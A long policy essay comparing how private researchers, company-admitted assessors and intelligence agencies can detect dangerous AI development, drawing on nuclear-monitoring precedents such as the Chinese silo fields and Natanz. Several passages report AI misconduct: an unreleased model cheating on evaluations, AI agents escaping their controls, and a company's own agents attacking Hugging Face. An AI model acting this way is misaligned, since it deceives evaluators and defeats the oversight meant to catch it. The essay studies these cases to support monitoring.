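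The Medicare intrusion in June would probably have qualified as a control incident. Under the practices, OpenAI would have been asked to tell CAISSI and the NSA about it and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that this sharing is voluntary except where existing law requires reports. A government that relies on voluntary reports has much the same problem as a charity, although a request from the NSA is harder to ignore.

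The European Commission has much stronger legal powers over companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which Euractiv first reported that week in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

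According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The headline figure of more than thirty companies in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) is therefore a poor guide to how many developers the Commission is questioning about safety. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had also questioned Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

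There is some confusion about whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that recipients may ignore a "simple" request, but that statement concerns the rules for AI systems, which are products built on models. It says that the requests to model providers are legally binding and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

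To do that well, it needs equipment and staff. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Its AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

These powers work best on companies that want to do business in Europe, and even then the Commission cannot intercept their communications to check whether they have told the truth. A foreign defence ministry with a secret laboratory has no reason to answer the Commission's questions. Finding that laboratory is a job for intelligence agencies, whose abilities are much harder to judge.

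### How well the agencies follow AI

The best public evidence about intelligence agencies' abilities is indirect. The NSA has a unit called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and GCHQ had an AI chief whom the British government could move to its institute. So both agencies have people working on AI, but they may spend their time using or protecting it rather than tracking other countries' projects.

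In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues, who showed drafts of their essay to officials in several governments, wrote that governments had not yet seriously evaluated how adversaries might threaten them with advanced AI and lacked the technical teams to investigate it. That may have changed in the two years since. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence service would notice a secret project with many researchers and chips. But they also think that large secret state facilities for AI probably do not exist yet. If they are right, no agency has had the chance to find one, so their expectation is untested.

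A forum post, *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, argues that outsiders tend to underestimate the agencies. The public hears mostly about incompetent departments, because their staff leave quickly and talk, while competent departments keep their staff and their secrets. This is a good reason to distrust anecdotes about incompetence, but it is not evidence that the hidden departments are good at following AI. Secrecy can also hide weak departments, and the agencies have made serious mistakes about secret weapons before.

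This public evidence doesn't show how many AI projects an agency has discovered before their owners announced them, how early it did so, or how often it raised a false alarm. People outside an intelligence agency can't check its forecasts the way anyone can check Epoch AI's, which were off by a few months for Colossus 2.

### Objections to relying on governments

An intelligence agency works for one government. If an American agency learned of a reckless project in an American military laboratory, it would have little reason to warn Brazil. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to solve this by having the United States and China watch each other. That may reassure both of them, but most other countries lack comparable satellites and interception, and would depend on what those two decided to reveal. Those other countries might well prefer a monitor that belonged to neither.

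Secrecy is a problem even when the government is only testing commercial models. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework deals with models' ability to hack. The White House disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It still had not released the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The European Commission has also not named the companies it questioned.

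Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An attacker could learn something from a detailed hacking test, and developers might train their models to pass a test they had seen. Neither reason applies to publishing how many models a government has tested or how many failed. Without those figures, the public cannot tell whether a testing programme is careful or idle. Critics of the White House's informal control over CAISSI also worry that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, and outsiders would have no way to notice if no assessments were published.

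The hardest objection to answer is that a government may want the dangerous capability for itself. Donald Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose is to ensure continued American leadership. Zelikow and colleagues also want to "secure democratic advantage", and they point out that governments that rely on AI companies for defence gain an interest in those companies' profits. An official in such a government might hesitate to publish a finding that would delay a valuable model.

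Supporters of government monitoring can reply that hostile states will seek these capabilities anyway, and that only another state can find out in time. This argument is persuasive for secret foreign projects, but much less so for domestic companies, where the same agency may be both monitor and customer. For example, the NSA, which is asked to receive reports of AI agents escaping their controls, also breaks into foreign computers. A good report would explain how the agent escaped, and the NSA might keep the technique secret for its own use.

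## The record of non-state monitors in arms control

Intelligence agencies' record on nuclear weapons is easier to check than their record on AI, which is mostly secret. Since the 1980s, private groups have watched some of the same test sites, enrichment plants and missile fields as the agencies, and officials have later disclosed some of what they knew. In the best-known cases, a government usually knew the main fact already, and the private group made it public or gave other people a way to check it.

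### Seismic stations at Semipalatinsk

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental charity, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to help scientists estimate the power of tests under the existing treaty limit of 150 kilotons.

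Seismologists estimate the power of an underground explosion from the size of its seismic waves. But rock weakens the waves by different amounts in different places, so the same explosion can look larger at one site than at another. Stations near a test site show how much the local rock weakens the waves, and also pick up high-frequency waves that fade over long distances.

In July 1986, Californian seismologists placed about a dozen instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the installation the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. In September 1987, the American and Soviet teams set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test how sensitive the stations were.

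The US government had already been recording Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union for decades, and the stations did not uncover a secret programme. The dispute was over how accurately the government could measure the tests. In their history of the test treaty negotiations between 1982 and 1990, van der Vink and Paine contend that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. If they are right, a private experiment was useful because it gave the public evidence that did not depend on either side in Washington.

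The project also set a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first arms limitation talks because it feared spies. By 1990 the two governments had ratified a treaty that let inspectors visit the sites of some peaceful nuclear explosions and, in some cases, use a local seismic network. Amramina and Pilipenko, the project's Russian historians, conclude that non-governmental organisations can achieve things that politicians cannot. That is hard to prove from this case, because Soviet policy was becoming more open anyway.

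The Soviet government also had its own reason to cooperate. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the authorities had approved the project to convince sceptics that instruments inside the country could verify a test ban. The authorities would probably not have admitted a group they expected to embarrass them.

### Who knew about Natanz first

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear facilities, at Natanz and Arak. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), the revelations set off one of the most intensive inspections in the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many people still credit the exiles with discovering the facilities.

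The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). His main evidence is a December 2002 article by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs's sources said that American analysts had suspected for about a year that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The analysts had worked from reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the article, the United States had given the IAEA the site's exact coordinates.

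That would put the tip in about June, some two months before the press conference. That December, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, also told a reporter that the agency had received the information about six months earlier. This confirmation from outside the US government matters because officials who have just been surprised in public have a motive to claim that they knew all along.

The exiles also got the site's purpose wrong, describing it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. Iran was building a plant to house centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, corrected the error in December using commercial satellite images. Lewis (2007) credits its analyst Corey Hinderstein with being the first to publicly identify the site as a centrifuge plant.

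It is still unclear how the exiles found out. Lewis thinks someone leaked them the American information, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a widespread belief that it came from Israeli intelligence. In either case, a state made the discovery and a political group announced it. A private AI monitor that accepts anonymous tips could unknowingly publish what a government wants known.

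Publication seems to have helped the inspectors. The institute's founder, David Albright, recalls in FDD's *The Iran Breakdown* (2025) that the IAEA kept asking to visit and Iran kept promising access the following month. The institute then took its findings to CNN. Albright says the IAEA director general's office was nervous beforehand and phoned afterwards to thank him. This is his own account, given more than twenty years later, but it is plausible because Iran could put off a confidential request more easily than a public one.

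The IAEA's reliance on a tip was typical. Baker examined the four countries in which the agency had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers that the UN had granted after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of these cases. The sample is small, but it is evidence against the idea that a multinational body could find secret AI projects without help from states.

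### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that China's nuclear expansion was "breathtaking". He did not show the public where it was happening. His warning prompted two groups of private analysts to search commercial satellite images of China.

Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, describes how his colleague Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, used a short video from Chinese state media to locate a previously unknown missile training area. Builders there had put inflatable domes over new silos, partly to hide them from satellites. The domes were so distinctive that they made other silos easier to find.

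In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a young researcher working with Lewis, found the same kind of shelter at about 120 sites near Yumen. The sites were roughly three kilometres apart and spread across some 700 square miles. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, explain that a high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles, so the field would have required more than 20 images, and nobody knew where to point the camera. Eveleth instead used coarser images from Planet, which photographed the whole area almost every day.

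Korda then searched outwards from Yumen and found a second field near Hami. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported 14 domes and 19 cleared patches of ground. It estimated from the outline of the grid that China would eventually build about 110 silos there.

Korda's essay rightly treats the discovery of the third silo field, near Ordos, as another open-source success, but Rod Lee, the analyst who announced it, worked for a US Air Force institute. Lee's paper, *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, used free Sentinel-2 images, so a charity could have done the same.

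The private analysts were fast, but they did not detect the silo fields when construction began. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* dates the three disclosures to 30 June, 26 July and 12 August 2021. Construction at Yumen had started in March 2020, about 15 months before the first disclosure, although most of it took place after February 2021. Lewis and Eveleth at first missed the earlier work and corrected the date after checking older images. Strategic Command presumably knew of at least some of the silos by April 2021, but how much earlier it knew is not public.

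Construction continued after publication. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (2021) put the three fields at up to 270 silos, and Korda's later total is 320. Publication did change the debate in the United States. According to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*, the discoveries seem to have convinced some people who had doubted the Pentagon's forecasts. Richard, the head of Strategic Command, welcomed the private searches, saying he usually has to pay someone to do that work. The command confirmed that the sites were silos, not wind farms as some Chinese media had suggested, but it kept pointing to the private findings instead of releasing its own.

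An article on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, stresses that commercial satellites had revealed the fields to the public without help from government images. This suited the Pentagon, which got public evidence for its warning without disclosing what its own satellites could see. If Richard had been exaggerating, private analysts would have had more trouble showing it, because they would have had to search much of northern China and find nothing.

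Even a correct count of silos does not show how many missiles a country has, because some silos may be empty. Lewis leaned towards the view that China would build more silos than missiles and move the missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to aim at every silo. Eveleth was neutral on this question. Similarly, analysts who know the capacity of an AI data centre may not know how much of it is being used.

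### Counting warheads

The Federation of American Scientists has spent decades estimating how many nuclear weapons each country has. Hans Kristensen, a researcher there, works from budget documents, treaty data, satellite images and records released under the US Freedom of Information Act. In 2010 he and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 American warheads when the Obama administration declassified the true figure of 5,113, which was about 0.25 per cent higher.

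Few private monitors have had such a clear test or done so well. But the test covered only one estimate for one country, the United States, which publishes far more about its weapons than most nuclear powers do.

China's arsenal is harder to count. In 2020 Kristensen and Korda put it at 350 warheads, according to Defense News, while the Pentagon said "low 200s". The estimates differed partly because the private count included weapons still in development. The Pentagon expected the stockpile to at least double over the decade. By the end of 2024 it had reached the low 600s, according to a Pentagon report quoted in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026). If the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was right, the stockpile had roughly tripled in about four years.

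An earlier article, Schneider (2024), in *The Chinese Nuclear Threat*, argues that the Pentagon's figures for China's arsenal had long been too low and that the Federation of American Scientists was by then repeating them. Schneider takes a much more alarmed view of the arsenal than the federation does, but the criticism raises a real problem, because a private group that borrows a government's number does not independently confirm it.

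The federation's figures are useful even when they are not fully independent. Korda says diplomats have found it easier to discuss nuclear forces with other countries when they can cite a third party's estimate, because they do not have to reveal anything secret.

### The 3,000 warheads

These four cases are famous partly because the private researchers were right or nearly right. People tend to forget such researchers' mistaken estimates, so nobody knows how many there have been. One failure, however, attracted enough attention to be well documented.

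In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist teaching at Georgetown University, asked his students to study China's network of military tunnels. They used commercial images, blogs, military journals and even a Chinese television drama. According to Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft*, the students concluded that the tunnels were probably hiding 3,000 nuclear weapons, about ten times other estimates. The Washington Post featured the finding, senior Pentagon officials passed it around, and Congress held a hearing.

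The tunnels were real, but the evidence for what was in them was extremely poor. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, traced the high warhead figures to Chinese bloggers asking about numbers they had seen on the web. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) traced the claims about bomb material to a mid-1990s post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. Lewis also objected that China didn't have enough plutonium for so many warheads.

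Other private researchers corrected the error quickly because they could read the same sources. Kristensen (2011) said in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* that the estimate was wrong by an order of magnitude. But the correction was less successful than the original story. The Washington Post declined to print Lewis's letter, and the high figures were still circulating in August 2012, when the head of Strategic Command rejected them (Federation of American Scientists, *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*).

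### When the agencies were wrong

On 11 May 1998 India exploded nuclear devices under the desert at Pokhran. Seismologists around the world recorded the main explosion, but American intelligence had given no warning of the tests. In 1995 US satellites had detected India preparing a test at the same site, and American diplomats had used the evidence to press the Indian government to stop. This gave Indian engineers a better idea of what to hide the next time. Private monitors that publish their methods also risk showing the people they monitor what to hide.

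In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found neither weapons stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence, told the Hoover Institution that the United States had few people in Iraq after weapons inspectors left. American information was "frozen in time", she said, so analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein was still doing what he had done before.

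Inspectors with access did better. IAEA staff returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. But according to Baker, before 1991 the IAEA had missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme in buildings next to the ones it was inspecting, because the inspection system concentrated on facilities that countries had declared. An assessor inside an AI company could miss a project in the same way if the company sets the scope of the assessment.

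Iraq is also an unusual example of how agencies go wrong. Another article on Good Authority reports that since the 1960s US intelligence has underestimated other countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as it has overestimated it. If that pattern holds for AI, an agency's silence about a foreign project offers little reassurance. The article also notes that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose agencies' failures but not their ordinary competence. Comparing agencies' worst mistakes with the most celebrated private discoveries therefore makes private monitors look better than they are.

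### What carries over to AI

Baker studied how far the nuclear experience applies to treaties on AI, doing most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He limits his optimism to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. The table combines his comparison with the cases above.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large fixed sites | Silos and enrichment plants are visible while under construction | So are most large data centres |
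| Supply | Uranium sources and nuclear plants are fairly widespread | Few factories can make the most advanced chips |
| Permitted and forbidden uses | The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material | The same chips can train a permitted or a forbidden model |
| Physical traces | Enrichment scatters uranium particles, and tests shake the ground | Heat and power use, which reveal little about the work |
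| What inspectors would count | Metal, missiles and warheads | Chips, but also software |
| Evidence of danger | Clear before governments negotiated | Some of the risks were still speculative in 2023 |

The silo searches are the closest precedent for outside monitoring of AI. The analysts had frequent images of a large area and were looking for a distinctive structure that took months to build. Analysts looking for a very large data centre would have much the same advantages, and its chips are easier to track from the start than uranium is.

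The seismic stations show how monitoring can begin with a small arrangement that both sides can tolerate. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can strengthen later. The stations are a poor precedent for detection, because training a model produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. The international sensor network picked up those waves from all six of North Korea's known tests.

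He also recommends developing ways to check what chips have been used for without exposing a company's secrets. Nuclear inspectors could weigh a container of uranium or count the covered warheads on a missile without learning how to build a weapon, but an AI inspector may need to examine code or a trained model, which is often what the developer wants to protect.

The comparison does not hold for software. Baker calls algorithms and data harder to track than chips. A finished model is harder still, because someone can copy it onto a few storage drives and run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than it took to train. Lewis could reject the claim of 3,000 warheads because each warhead needs plutonium and China had too little to make that many. If someone claimed that a foreign laboratory held ten stolen copies of a dangerous model, an outsider could not refute it the same way, because copying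 a model requires no scarce material.

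## What private bodies and intelligence agencies can each find out about AI

Little is public about what intelligence agencies know about AI, so any comparison with private bodies has to start from what each can get access to.

The table covers eight things a monitor might want to detect. "Shown" means someone has published such a finding about AI. "Inferred" means the observer's access and methods should allow the observer to detect something, but no public case confirms this.

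| What to detect | Private outsider | Assessor admitted by the developer | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Location, stage of construction, approximate power (shown) | Exact power and number of chips, if the agreement covers them (inferred) | The same from sharper images, sometimes for a hidden site too (inferred) |
| A large training run | An upper limit on its size, from the site's capacity (inferred) | Its size, purpose and intermediate versions (inferred) | Plans and dates, from messages or an informant (inferred) |
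| How an unreleased model behaves | Little, unless someone leaks it (inferred) | Abilities, and cheating on tests (shown) | Test results, if a developer shares them or the agency steals them (inferred) |
| Weak safety practices | Complaints from insiders, such as shortened tests (shown) | Specific holes in the monitoring of AI agents (shown) | Holes it finds while breaking in (inferred) |
| An incident | What the victim or an official discloses (shown) | The course of a known incident (shown); one the company has missed (inferred) | Traces in networks it already watches (inferred) |
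| A false statement or a breached permit | Visible cases, such as extra gas turbines (shown) | Claims that internal records contradict (inferred) | The same, but with little reason to publish (inferred) |
| A secret project run by a foreign state | A suspicious building, probably not its purpose (inferred) | Nothing, because the state would not admit one (inferred) | Budget, staff, suppliers and purpose (inferred) |
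| A project using a few hundred chips | Almost nothing without an insider (inferred) | Only a project at a developer that admits the assessor (inferred) | Possibly its existence, through an informant or intercepted messages (inferred) |

Epoch AI's database and the Federation of American Scientists' two case studies provide most of the evidence of what outsiders can find out. The evidence for assessors comes largely from METR, which found holes in two companies' monitoring. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by getting at hidden information, according to Business Standard.

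Intelligence agencies keep their findings on AI secret, so their column is based on their legal powers and their record in nuclear monitoring, where they usually knew the main fact before private groups did. The column could easily overstate what they can find out about AI, because an agency that intercepts a developer's messages still needs someone who can tell an important training result from a routine one.

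What an agency can find out also depends on its country, because most of the leading developers are American and a country's laws usually restrict spying on its own companies. American agencies have the largest budgets, but they may be less free to spy on OpenAI or Anthropic than a Chinese or French service would be. Their clearest advantage over private bodies is in finding out about foreign state projects.

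### Money, staff and speed

The United States appropriated $101.1 billion for intelligence in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CSIS. The money funded 18 organisations and was more than the combined budgets of the State Department, the FBI and NASA.

METR had around 35 employees when Business Insider reported on its staffing this year. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, Business Standard reports. Even if METR spent all of that in one year, the American intelligence budget would be about 1,400 times METR's spending. The intelligence budget is roughly 290,000 times the $345,800 that the forecasting group Sentinel asked for in 2024.

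These ratios don't measure efficiency. The $101.1 billion also pays for watching armies, missiles and terrorist groups, and the share that goes to AI is not public. If an agency has found a secret AI laboratory, the total includes the cost of finding it, but there is no public record of the discovery.

Private bodies also use a lot of information that others paid to produce. European taxpayers fund the free Sentinel-2 images that Epoch AI uses to date construction, and the US government is the largest customer of the American companies that sell sharper images. SpaceX's lawyers and accountants prepared the filing that confirmed the number of chips at Colossus 2. METR's team at Anthropic works in the company's offices, using records that its engineers created. Charities can also get information almost free from whistleblowers, who risk their careers to reveal it.

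States also paid to develop much of the technology. Between 1959 and 1972 the United States launched 145 reconnaissance missions under its CORONA programme, whose first successful flight photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. No private group could do anything similar at that time. Planet Labs now has more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, and analysts can buy the pictures.

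More money would not quickly give METR more capacity. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was short of talent, not funds, and was struggling to hire enough researchers. Its job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year, and the $71 million could pay 35 people that much for four years. METR needs people who understand frontier models well enough to find what a developer's own staff have missed, and developers want to hire the same people. The six researchers at Anthropic are about a sixth of a staff of 35, so a few more placements of that size would leave hardly anyone for METR's other work.

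Government institutes have to recruit from the same small group, usually on public salaries. An intelligence agency can offer access to secret information and legal authority instead of higher pay, which will attract some people, but they need security clearance before they can start.

Outsiders are fastest when the evidence is outdoors. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives an example from the war with Iran. An Iranian drone killed six American service members at an operations centre in Kuwait, and on 2 March CNN published satellite images of the smoking building before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. The Pentagon knew what had happened to its own building, so CNN was faster only at telling the public, but a private monitor that wants to inform the public needs that kind of speed.

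Evidence inside a company takes longer to reach the public. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face attack 44 days after it ended, and they could not start until OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. An intelligence agency already watching the network might learn of such an attack within hours, but it might then take months to decide what it could tell anyone without exposing a source.

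### Cost and delay for the same finding

A fairer comparison would take facts that both a private body and an agency established, and ask what each spent and how long each took. For cost, the sum is:

Cost per correct finding = (staff time + data bought) ÷ findings that proved right

Work on false alarms counts towards a group's cost but not towards its correct findings, so frequent false alarms raise its cost per correct finding. Delay is the number of days between the event and the first assessment confident enough to act on.

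In an invented example, a charity spends $300,000 a year tracking data centres and publishes 30 findings, of which 24 are correct, at $12,500 per correct finding. An agency's data centre unit spends $3 million and makes 30 correct findings, at $100,000 each. These include all 24 of the charity's correct findings, which the agency made 60 days earlier on average. For those 24, the government is paying $87,500 more per finding for two months' extra notice. That is probably poor value for a building that takes two years to finish. But if AI agents carried out an attack lasting three days, a finding delayed by 60 days would be useless as a warning.

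The other six findings should be considered separately, because the charity could not make them however much it spent. They might include the discovery of the one site that a hostile government had buried.

Charities could publish their half of these figures now. They should report both what they paid and what the total would have been had they paid a fair price for the free data they used. A parliamentary committee or an inspector general with access to an agency's secret files could pick 20 facts about AI that have since become public and look up when the agency first reported each one. It could then publish the agency's median lead over private researchers and the number of errors, without revealing any sources.

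Such a test would leave out everything that is still secret, so it could not measure an agency's full value. But it would show where private work is good enough for a government to rely on.

### Planet Labs' restrictions in 2026

Private researchers' low costs can be misleading if the research relies on images that somebody else controls. Planet Labs' restrictions during the war with Iran are the best recent test of that dependence.

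Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days on 6 March 2026. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to two weeks and added Iran. Planet says nobody ordered these first steps. It consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said "It is Planet's decision", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

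On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Compliance was voluntary, and Planet applied the restriction retroactively to images taken since about 8 March. It then released images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its archive for the region, which would mean a gap of about four months. But Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which relays a New York Times opinion piece from November, reports that Planet had only partly restored access by then. The open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger, who co-wrote the opinion piece, says the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

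The US government can legally stop such sales through the licence that every American satellite operator needs, a power known as shutter control. According to CJR, it has never formally used this power. Under rules from 2020, any restriction is to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. The government can achieve much the same result by making a request to a company that depends on its contracts, and those limits may not apply to a request. Vantor, another large American supplier, also restricted its images of the region but said it was following its own policies.

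The restrictions harmed war reporting much more than they would have harmed AI monitoring. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, so even the four-day delay was too long. A two-week delay would make little difference to someone tracking the construction of a data centre.

An analyst who goes four months without images can miss major construction. The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates went from unfinished foundations to nearly complete steelwork in about four months. If the analyst gets the missing images later, they can reconstruct what happened, but too late to give early warning.

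Some researchers bought substitute images from South Korean suppliers or from Airbus in France, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. The Washington Post used images released by Iran and checked them against older Planet images and free European ones. It counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

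The European Commission also controls access to the free European satellite images. In October, Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, found that Sentinel images of Gaza, Israel and some nearby areas had been arriving about 24 hours late since 28 March. The Commission then confirmed that it restricts some images but did not say which places are affected, according to Libnanews' *Satellitenbilder* (2026).

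A former head of the US Office of Space Commerce said in the New York Times piece that Chinese companies quickly offered images of the places that American companies had stopped showing. In principle this helps monitoring organisations, but on 8 May the US government imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran. An American charity that bought from one of them could be breaking the law.

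No government is known to have asked suppliers to withhold satellite images of AI data centres, but one that came to regard the centres as military sites could do so. Intelligence agencies with their own satellites would still be able to photograph the sites. A private monitor can prepare by holding contracts with suppliers in several countries and keeping a copy of every image its licences allow it to keep.

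### Fast progress kept secret inside one company

Satellite images would be of little use if the most important development took place in data centres that everyone already knew about. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced future systems internally first. If a company's AI systems took over most of its research and began improving its models several times faster than before, the public might not find out until the change was well under way.

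A company might keep a breakthrough secret because news of it could make rivals work harder, attract foreign spies, or prompt the government to regulate the company or take it over. The company would also have less reason to sell its best model to the public if the model was more valuable for internal research.

Large projects have always been difficult to keep secret because they need many people, who may talk to outsiders. AI workers would make secrecy easier because a small group of senior scientists at a company could direct thousands of AI agents. These agents cannot go home or phone a journalist, and the company can erase their memories. The company could also move most of its human staff to other projects, tell each team only what it needed to know, and use AI to watch for leaks.

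There are good objections to this picture. Research on that scale could cost tens of billions of dollars, and investors usually want to see products and customers. Competing developers are also close to one another in capability, and cheap models can already do much of what expensive ones can, so a modest secret lead might not be worth much. If a sudden leap is possible at all, one of the largest developers will probably make it. Outsiders would then need to watch only a few well-known companies, which is far easier than searching the world for hidden laboratories.

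The company could still make money by selling weaker models while it used its best one internally. Progress that feels steady inside the company can also look sudden from outside. If a developer releases a model every six months and its research speeds up fourfold, the public will see nothing unusual until the next release, which will contain two years of progress at the old pace.

An outsider might not notice that a company had far more chips than its customers needed. If an estimate of the company's computing capacity could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and an estimate of its customers' use by a factor of two, the two errors together could create an apparent 2.8-fold gap where none existed. The true gap would be larger than that only if internal work occupied more than about 64 per cent of the chips. Even then the explanation might be innocent, since developers normally use many chips to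 train and test new models. A halt to junior hiring or published research would be another hint, but a company could attribute either to saving money or protecting trade secrets.

An assessor inside the company could find out much more with three fairly simple questions:

- How much better is the best internal model than the best released one?
- What share of the computing goes to AI agents doing research?
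- How much of the research do people still check?

If the assessor asked every month, the answers would show a rapid change. METR's access at Anthropic might be enough for this. Transluce could not warn the public under its agreement with OpenAI, which forbids publishing results about models used only internally.

Employees might still raise the alarm, but an unsupported claim that AI had begun to improve itself would sound like the industry's usual hype. To be convincing, an employee would need evidence such as records of the model doing the research, or internal messages in which managers discussed it. Staff who think they might have to make such a report should decide in advance what evidence would justify it and whom they would tell.

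A foreign intelligence agency would have strong reasons to look for such a project and might find it by breaking into the company's computers, but it would also have strong reasons to steal the model and tell nobody. The company's own government could learn about the project lawfully, but it might also want to keep the lead secret. An assessor who can publish is therefore a better source of public warning about such a project than any agency, provided that the company has given the assessor access.

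A company probably couldn't hide such a change for years. Hiding it for a few months is much more plausible, and if research were moving four times as fast, a few months would matter a lot.

### What AI tools could change

AI could make reading public records much less work. A small charity could use it to go through every planning application in a country, compare thousands of satellite images, or translate Chinese procurement notices each morning. Sentinel already uses AI to sort its news. These tools help outsiders make better use of public records, but they don't give access to records that a company keeps private.

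Assessors have more to gain, because they often have more material than they can read, but they also need very accurate tools. OpenAI's security team had billions of runs to search after the Hugging Face attack. If a tool wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a billion harmless runs, it would produce ten million false alarms. Six people who each checked 100 a day would need more than 45 years to get through them. If the tool wrongly flagged only one run in a million, they would have 1,000 to check and could finish in two days.

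A low false alarm rate is useless if the tool also misses real incidents. Assessors can test for this by planting records of invented incidents and counting how many the tool finds. They should also read a random sample of the runs it marked as harmless. These checks are needed because the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their own AI agents were often wrong or overconfident.

A more ambitious idea is to let an AI auditor read records that a company will not show to people. The company and the monitor would first agree on a question, such as whether any agent ran commands on an outside server without permission in June. The auditor would search all the relevant records, report its answer and how sure it was, and list any records that seemed to be missing. The operator would then delete the auditor's copy of the data. Because the monitor would never see the company's code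 or its customers' messages, companies would have much less reason to object on trade secret grounds.

The company and the monitor would both have to trust the auditor, which is hard to arrange. The company could leave out or alter records before the auditor saw them. The monitor would want proof that the agreed program was running, and the company would want proof that nothing could leak. If the auditor was built on the company's own model, it might share the faults it was meant to find. Using the same model to audit every company would also be risky, since one blind spot would affect all the audits.

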